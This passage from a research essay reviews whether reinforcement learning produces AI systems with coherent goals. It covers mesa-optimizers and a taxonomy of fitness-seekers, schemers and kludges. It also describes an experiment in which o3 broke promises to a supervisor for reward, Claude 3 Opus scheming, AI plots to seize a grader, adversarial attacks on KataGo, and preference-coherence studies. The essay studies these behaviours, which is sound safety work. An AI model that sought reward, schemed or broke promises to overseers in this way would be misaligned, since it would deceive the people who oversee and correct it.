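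The score appears in this calculation only as a multiplier. The model need not receive it as an input or represent it, and nothing in the rule gives the model a desire for reward. The rule also cannot directly strengthen an action that the model never tries.

### Reinforcement without a wish for reward

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, with each press triggering an update to the robot's network. At that moment, the network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, pick it up". Turner argues that if the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have no reason to press the button for the sake of reward, because doing so would train it to press buttons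 instead of clearing rubbish.

Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only by reaching the bin, and the bin is the only red object around, then it earns the same reward whether it wants reward, wants to reach the bin or wants to reach red things. Similarly, evolution selected for inclusive fitness but did not produce animals that want inclusive fitness.

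Turner left open the possibility that a network could come to want reward. If thoughts about reward lead to a rewarded action, the update strengthens those thoughts too. Turner originally saw no reason for a network to have such thoughts early in training, but conceded in 2025 that a language model might already have them from its training on text.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what the system itself optimizes. A designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't optimize anything. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can be any that led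 to good performance in training, so an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might later head for doors, or for anything red.

They also asked when training would produce such a search, and proposed that it picks the amount of search x that maximizes

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training supplies P bits of optimization, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. N kinds of situation need different policies, and building a network that can do x bits of search itself uses f(x) of the P bits. Take P = 100 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and each kind gets 50.5 bits (49.5 from training and 1 from search), compared with 50 if the network does no search. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, and each gets 10 bits, all from search, instead of 5.

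Variety therefore favours search, at least in this toy model. Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on computing time to favour stored habits instead, because these run faster than search. They also assumed that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, and admitted that this needed further work. Their argument gives some reason to expect varied training to produce sharply defined structure, but they assumed much of what a sharply defined goal would require.

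### Three kinds of motive that fit training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these ideas into one framework. The framework's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. How much training strengthens a pattern depends on the pattern's effects on behaviour. A motive for X is a pattern that favours actions the AI predicts will lead to X.

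To find out which motives do well, they draw a causal graph. For a coding agent whose reward combines test results with the score from a reward model, a network that rates answers, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Deployment is the period when people use the AI for real work. A motive can aim at any point along this chain, and three kinds can reach the highest possible reward:

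| Kind | What it pursues for its own sake | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | Reward leads to influence |
| Schemer | A result of having influence, such as more paperclips in the distant future | It needs to be deployed to bring about that result |
| Kludge | Several things that lead to reward, each in its own contexts | Together they cover the training tasks |

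The kludge is the machine counterpart of the adaptation-executor. It might include a motive to pass tests, a motive to please the reward model and a habit of closing every bracket. The developers' intended motive usually scores slightly lower than all three kinds because graders make mistakes. If a test is wrong, for example, an AI that wants only to write correct code will score lower than one that passes the test anyway.

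A fitness-seeker or a schemer might have a sharply defined goal, but a kludge would not. Even a schemer need not have a single goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus occasionally schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. A set of motives, as they define it, can describe any behaviour, just as a utility function can. They regard this as an advantage because it lets them compare goals and rote habits within one framework.

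### Why varied and long tasks may favour a general motive

A kludge does badly in situations its parts don't cover. Suppose an AI faces a new kind of task and has no suitable habit for it, but can work out what the grader will reward. Attempts guided by that knowledge will score higher, so training will strengthen a general motive such as reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each passage. A general pattern is useful in more places, so training strengthens it more often.

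*Physics of RL*, a mathematical model published in March 2026, makes the argument more precise. In the model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Training makes the more successful approach more common, each approach improves with use, and progress in one environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as local skills do, it comes to dominate once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

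The result depends on treating the two approaches as separate skills. But an AI that reasons about its grader still has to write the program, and one commenter suggested that training might then just improve its programming. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real training run.

Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success at long tasks goes with "wanting" in a behavioural sense. We would start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. An AI that switched to a new target after each setback would seldom finish a project that took weeks.

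Soares argues convincingly that long tasks favour consistent pursuit of a goal within each task, but the goal can change from one task to the next. An AI might spend one week overcoming every obstacle to repairing a company's database and the next week doing the same for a competitor. One commenter predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks without any general goal that carried over between situations. A later reviewer added that a system could have both a motive to finish a project and a motive to act with integrity, with the second prevailing when they conflict.

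### Why local habits may be enough

Developers may use too few kinds of reward to make a general motive necessary. Thousands of programming tasks can share one reward function, and Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a model could then get the maximum reward by having a separate motive for each reward function.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed something similar with strategies in a small language model. They invented a form of arithmetic with two kinds of problem. One asks for the result of a series of steps, which suits working forward, and the other gives the result and asks for the starting number, which suits working backward. A model that had learned both methods at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95 percent on problems with more steps than it had seen before. Models that had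 learned only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60 percent and did not develop a new one. The experiment covered only one narrow task, and it tested methods of calculation rather than motives. Still, rewarding outcomes here produced a model with a set of local methods, all learned in earlier training, and a way of choosing between them.

Earlier training also influences what reinforcement learning can find. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have raised their scores, because they never tried those methods. Small initial differences can also grow during training. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic, the strategies the AI explores first can affect which solution training reaches. Similarly, in the policy-gradient example above, one lucky success doubled the chance that the model would edit the test again.

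Local habits also save time, because an AI that goes straight to running the tests doesn't have to work out why passing them is worthwhile. An AI with a general motive can save time too, by using the same habits and overriding them only when they would lower the score. But it has to recognise when to override them. Training also stops long before behaviour is optimal, so it may never replace a patchwork of habits that scores slightly worse.

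### Three reward types and a fourth

Suppose training uses three types of reward: tests passed, a reward model's rating, and a match with an answer key. A kludge with a separate local motive for each type scores 0.90 on all three (the numbers here are invented). A general motive, "work out how the grader will score this and do well by that standard", also scores 0.90, so training favours neither. If training penalizes long attempts, and working out the scoring takes enough extra time to lose 0.02, the kludge is slightly ahead.

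Developers then add a fourth type, which rewards programs for running quickly:

| Reward type | Kludge of three motives | General motive |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Reward model's rating | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Match with answer key | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Running time | 0.30 | 0.78 |

If all four types are equally common, the kludge averages 0.75 and the general motive 0.855. If a fraction q of the tasks are of the new type, the two are level when

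0.90 − 0.60q = 0.88 − 0.10q, so q = 0.04

Below 4 percent, the kludge has the higher average. Above that, the general motive leads until the kludge gains a fourth local motive, for fast programs, that also scores 0.90. The kludge is then ahead everywhere. The general motive therefore gains most when new types of reward keep arriving faster than local motives can form. Its gains on the new type may also spread to the other three, because the same motive applies there and lowers the score by only 0.02.

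With no penalty for time and no new types, the scores are equal, and factors other than pressure determine which motives the AI develops. Mallen and Shlegeris list several, which favour different motives. A preference for simplicity favours one goal over a list. The large number of possible long-term goals favours schemers, since nearly any of them gives a reason to score well. Speed favours kludges. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to reason from its final goal to the need for reward, and that extra reasoning doesn't raise its score.

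### Reward-seeking and its varieties

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a general motive of this sort in OpenAI's o3. They took saved copies of the model from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another version on documents with the two preferences reversed. In the test, the AI had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish its task.

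A copy of the AI from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, the AI also followed the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

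A kludge of habits that took no account of graders would not have responded like this, so the experiment is good evidence that a more general motive grew stronger during this run. It doesn't show that the AI had only one goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of an AI in a given set of situations, since it might think about graders in programming tasks and follow simpler habits in ordinary conversation. Their measure also can't distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that cheating for reward is not enough to show reward-seeking, because an AI that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may just have a narrow habit.

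Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers that want reward for the whole attempt, those that want a high return for the current action alone, and those that want influence in deployment. When the only reward comes at the end, the return on every action equals the reward for the attempt, so the first two types behave identically in training. But they might act differently in a plot to seize control of the grader, because it would take many coordinated actions.

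An "honest test" could separate reward-seekers from influence-seekers. Developers would credibly offer an AI the maximum reward for doing something harmful, but would retrain it if it accepted. A reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to stay in use. Developers who kept discarding the AIs that accepted might therefore end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. Choosing which AIs to keep also applies optimization pressure, and can favour a different goal from the one that earned the most reward in training.

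Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, describes current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. An AI's motives may also change after training, for example if one copy adopts an ambitious goal and passes it on to others through shared memory. Reward has no clear meaning in many situations outside training, so an AI that reflected on its goals might stop pursuing it. A weak long-term goal could then become dominant, because an AI that cares only about its current reward has little reason to make sure it still cares about reward later.

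## What game-playing networks show

Games offer the cleanest test of what heavy training produces, because winning is an exact objective, developers can run millions of games, and some of the resulting networks are small enough for researchers to trace how they choose a move. The results differ for the three senses of "crisp". Networks can develop planning that nobody built into them, which is evidence of crisp structure. A program stronger than any human can still lose to weak opponents, which counts against crisp behaviour. An agent can also do very well in training even though the training has not determined which goal it learned.

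### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move, but it has no built-in planner or model of the game.

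The researchers looked for plans by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes between boxes and targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

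Plans that a probe can read might still have no influence on the agent's moves, so the researchers tried changing them. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. Edits to the last of the network's three layers made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. In the first layer, the box edits worked in only 56 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for random edits.

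In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store the plan. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network's weights extend routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Clearing stored information from 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced the solve rate by 41 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 channels that don't store plans. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main features.

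That is good evidence of convergence on one structure, at least for one game and one network design. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. The Sokoban network's design also makes planning unusually easy to learn and to find, because its memory is laid out like the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, since it searches for whatever scores well on an internal objective. That objective differs slightly from the reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the numbers that represent a route in the network don't fall as the route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route, but only because the growing segments of that route meet first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

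### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It processes a position once and rates every legal move, yet it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

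If the network looks ahead, information about the player's following move should affect its choice of the current one. To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position, ran the network on both versions, and copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original. They then measured how far this lowered the odds of the correct move. Copying the activity for the square where the player's following move would land had the same average effect as cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 percent. A probe could also identify the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

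These puzzles favour look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. The experiment also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that it does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

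Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the correct move at an earlier layer but didn't choose it in the final output. More than a fifth of these were checkmates in two. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and 87 percent of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

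Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the search program, and on these puzzles that search gave the correct move 93 percent of the weight on average, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. Positions like these probably never came up in training, where a preference for safety usually helps. Leela's network is nearly the reverse of the giant table of chess moves, because its look-ahead finds the right move but the network plays another.

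### How weak opponents beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked a version whose training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. They trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of that version, using about 14 percent as much computing power. KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, where it is already well above the best humans, KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to this opponent. At 10 million visits, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

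The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

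KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like these. The original attacker then stopped winning, but further training restored its success, with 47 percent of games won at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two defences of their own:

| Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
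|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different network design, the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attack in the table used a new trick to get KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The others were variations on the ring. The defences still made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

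According to its training site, KataGo began using transformers in its main training run in August 2026. The attacks above predate those networks, so they don't show whether the current program has the same weakness. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained did have it, so switching to transformers doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Whether KataGo follows a dominated strategy

The convergence argument's first premise is that strong and general pressure removes dominated strategies. KataGo was under strong pressure to win, yet it repeatedly made losing moves when better ones were available. These defeats are not evidence of circular preferences, because a strategy is dominated only if it is worse by the agent's own evaluation, and KataGo mistakenly rated its losing moves highly. But the defeats still undermine much of the premise. If training left in a mistake that loses whole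 games, it could also leave in inconsistent preferences that do far less harm to its results.

The defender has a better answer, which is to point to the word "general". KataGo mostly played copies of itself, which seldom built these rings, so training put little pressure on the flaw, as with the rare flaws discussed earlier. On this reading the premise holds, but only for situations that the pressure covers. A developer who wanted to rely on it would need to know which situations those were, and KataGo's very high average performance did not reveal the flaw.

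The defeats are also relevant to Yudkowsky's weaker claim that people will be unable to predict an advanced agent's large inconsistencies. Anyone who knows the ring attack can predict a very large blunder by KataGo, a superhuman player, so great skill alone does not make such inconsistencies unpredictable. But KataGo is a poor counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns agents that can correct themselves, because it cannot examine or retrain itself.

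### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

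Touching the coin by accident makes the agent look better than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent kept running straight ahead whenever it had passed the coin.

As with Turner's robot and the red bin, the two goals earned exactly the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either one, however long training lasted. Which goal the network pursued depended on something else in the network or the training method.

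The agent may not have had a single goal, even a wrong one. It consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and each time kept moving right, into positions that the critic rated lower. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's moves fit the goal of going right, although the two had trained together on the same reward.

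It can be clear that something is an agent even when its goal is uncertain. In a small grid, researchers compared how well a path was explained by an agent heading for some square and by a mechanism following fixed rules. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent. One that had memorized a route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of about 7 percent. An exact definition therefore separated these cases clearly, even when the agent had the wrong goal. But the method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

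### Whether wider training would fix this

These failures may come from narrow training, and for the coin, the evidence supports this explanation. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 1 percent of the possible reward. It would still touch the coin by accident in about half of those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

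Developers can vary an agent's training levels to narrow down what goal it has learned, but they have to know what to vary. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so it could not succeed by learning to go to a fixed position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Varying the line's position had not settled whether the goal was a colour or a shape. Each further variation can rule out some rival goals, but only those that would make the agent behave differently in the new levels.

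There is more theoretical reason for hope in Go. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they suggest that enough varied attacks might eventually make a program secure. But finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Other methods may find weaknesses that self-play misses. Some train against a whole population of opponents, while MAESTRO, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), chooses opponents and environments together to challenge the agent. So far, though, the Go program that had trained through nine rounds of attacks still lost most of its games at 512 visits to a new attacker trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power.

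## Whether language models have one consistent set of preferences

A Go program has one exact objective, which is to win. Nobody can write down a similar objective for a language model, which learns first from text by millions of people with conflicting aims and then from several kinds of reward. To find out whether this training produces a single ranking of outcomes, researchers have mostly asked models to choose between them.

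### From forced choices to scores

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time and so appear indifferent between all of them.

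They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a noise level σ(x). For every comparison, the statistical model draws a score for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and that spread, and the higher score wins. This gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the noise levels 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction is then 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, so x should win about 73 percent of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and noise levels until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. If the match is good, the language model's choices look like those of a system with one slightly noisy ranking.

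### The case for consistency

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from very small ones up to Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured scale by MMLU score, the result on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Assigning each outcome a fixed utility predicted a model's choices better when the model had a higher MMLU score. For the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1 percent. The more capable models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility.

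These findings concern crisp behaviour, at least in answers to questions. Probes also gave some evidence of structure, since they could predict an outcome's fitted score from the internal activity of larger models, though not from that of the smallest. But as with the Sokoban player, a probe alone doesn't show that the network uses the information.

One trend in the same data is evidence against consistency. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. A hyperbolic discounter might value a sum due in t months at the sum divided by 1 + 0.1t. It would take $1,000 today over $1,080 in a month (worth $982 to it), but it would prefer $1,080 in 13 months (worth $470) to $1,000 in 12 (worth $455). If it applied the same curve again a year later, it would reverse that second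 choice, and a trader could charge it a fee for each change of mind.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a narrower and more exact test. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, chose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk, and had to answer immediately with a single letter. Whenever one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. To test transitivity, the researchers took sets of three portfolios in which a model's first two comparisons implied an order, and checked whether the third agreed. It agreed 95.7 to 100 percent of the time for eleven of the models, and 85.7 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

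The models did much worse on a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. In this test, the third portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. If its arrival multiplied or divided the odds by a factor r, the model scored

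2 / (1 + r)

so a score of 1 means no change. The best average, 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, corresponds to a shift in the odds of about 17 percent. The worst, 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a fifteenfold shift. Such shifts mostly changed how strongly a model favoured a portfolio without changing which one it favoured, so they would alter its choice only when the two were nearly level.

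The position of the options also affected the models' choices. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before testing transitivity, so someone who asks each question only once may get less consistent answers than the scores suggest. Consistency was also easy on this task, because any fixed rule that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return will rank all portfolios without a cycle. There is no such ready-made rule for comparing a parrot with a change in property law.

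### Small improvements that lower an option's appeal

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each one gradually better or worse, producing seven-step ladders. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, a person being happy for ten minutes, and the seventh is the most intense happiness of the person's life. They then compared every step with the same alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A model that prefers ordinary happiness to saving the alligator should also prefer intense happiness to saving it. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, since it also prefers intense happiness to ordinary happiness.

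In this example, from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the person's happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. Ajayi and colleagues compared 100 ladders with 30 alternatives each, and asked about each pair 20 times. Across 16 set-ups, some of which used the same model with written reasoning turned on or off, an average of only 59.5 percent of the comparisons showed no dip anywhere on the ladder. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, however, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time.

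Reasoning before answering usually raised the share without a dip. The share rose from 25.3 to 58.2 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1 to 74.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 41.3 to 58.6 percent for the full GPT-5.4. It also rose for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score (80.1 percent), and for Nemotron 3 Super, but fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size did not reliably predict the score, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

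These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to from the headline numbers. A ladder fails if it has a single dip, so if each of its six steps up had an independent 8 percent chance of a dip, only about 60 percent of ladders would pass. Neighbouring steps are also close in value, while three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart. A model could therefore rank very different outcomes reliably and still be inconsistent about similar ones, much as natural selection makes animals most consistent about choices with large consequences.

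The test also favours models that hardly respond to the ladder. A model that saved the alligator at every step would pass, because its choices would never dip. Claude Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the share of comparisons without a dip but reduced the share with a statistically clear upward trend. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models sticking to one answer rather than tracking the value of each step more accurately. The study is good evidence against perfectly crisp behaviour but weaker evidence about which model comes closest to it.

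### One noisy ranking or several

An inconsistent chooser might have one ranking and apply it carelessly, or it might switch between several rankings that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared pairs of options, judging which joke was funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which city was larger, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

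The test relies on a property of single rankings. Suppose a model always picks A over B, and picks B over C 60 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and equal noise on every item, A is further above C than above B, so A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, which is always. If the model instead uses the ranking A, B, C for 60 percent of its answers and C, A, B for the other 40 percent, A still always beats B and B still beats C 60 percent of the time, but A beats C only 60 percent of the time.

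Chawla and colleagues measured the average size of such shortfalls over all sets of three items. They then found the single noisy ranking that best fitted each model's choices, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real ones. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfalls were too large to be chance. This held even when the researchers used only answers to one wording with the options in one order. GPT-OSS 20B even produced a complete cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

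The assumption of equal noise matters because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with noise of 0.1 for A and B but 3 for C, then A beats B more than 99.9 percent of the time but beats C only 63 percent of the time. So the shortfalls alone do not rule out a single ranking in which some items are much noisier than others. A cycle like the one about the athlete is harder to explain that way, because in their formula the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time, whatever the noise.

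Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture, in which the language model draws one of up to five rankings at random and answers from it. This is like a committee whose members take turns, unlike the committees with vetoes described earlier. The mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. But the fitted mixture had only one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B's judgments about whom to sacrifice.

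The extra rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than rival sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, had several rankings of American cities by population. Two of them put Denver, the 19th largest, in third place, almost level with New York, while the main one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues also found more than one ranking in human answers to the driverless-car questions, though those answers came from many people. For jokes and moral dilemmas, however, the study gives some reason to doubt that these models have one clearly defined goal, because the ranking that determines an answer may change from one answer to the next.

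### Whether stated preferences guide action

A ranking inferred from forced choices is a goal only if the system also acts on it in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step toward testing this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option that ranked highest in their own forced choices more than 60 percent of the time. These were still questions about preferences, so the answers don't show whether the models act on the ranking.

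Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave work to seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. They first fitted scores to each model's choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting government policies. The scores predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fit.

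Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promises. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

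| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences between the two promised outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The effect of urging shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes work as incentives.

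A defender of stated preferences could answer that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and so had no reason to work harder. The result for harmful causes weakens this reply, since that promise did change the quality of the work. But it doesn't refute the reply, because a model might have a trained habit of doing worse whenever harm is mentioned, whether or not it expects the harm to happen. Such a habit would suggest a kludge more than a system that pursues its highest-ranked outcomes wherever it can.

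*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that preferences predicted some behavior but not all of it, in a study of five frontier models. All five gave donation advice that matched their own preferences and refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they ranked lower, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the work was connected with something they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The study found no effect on complex tasks with many steps.

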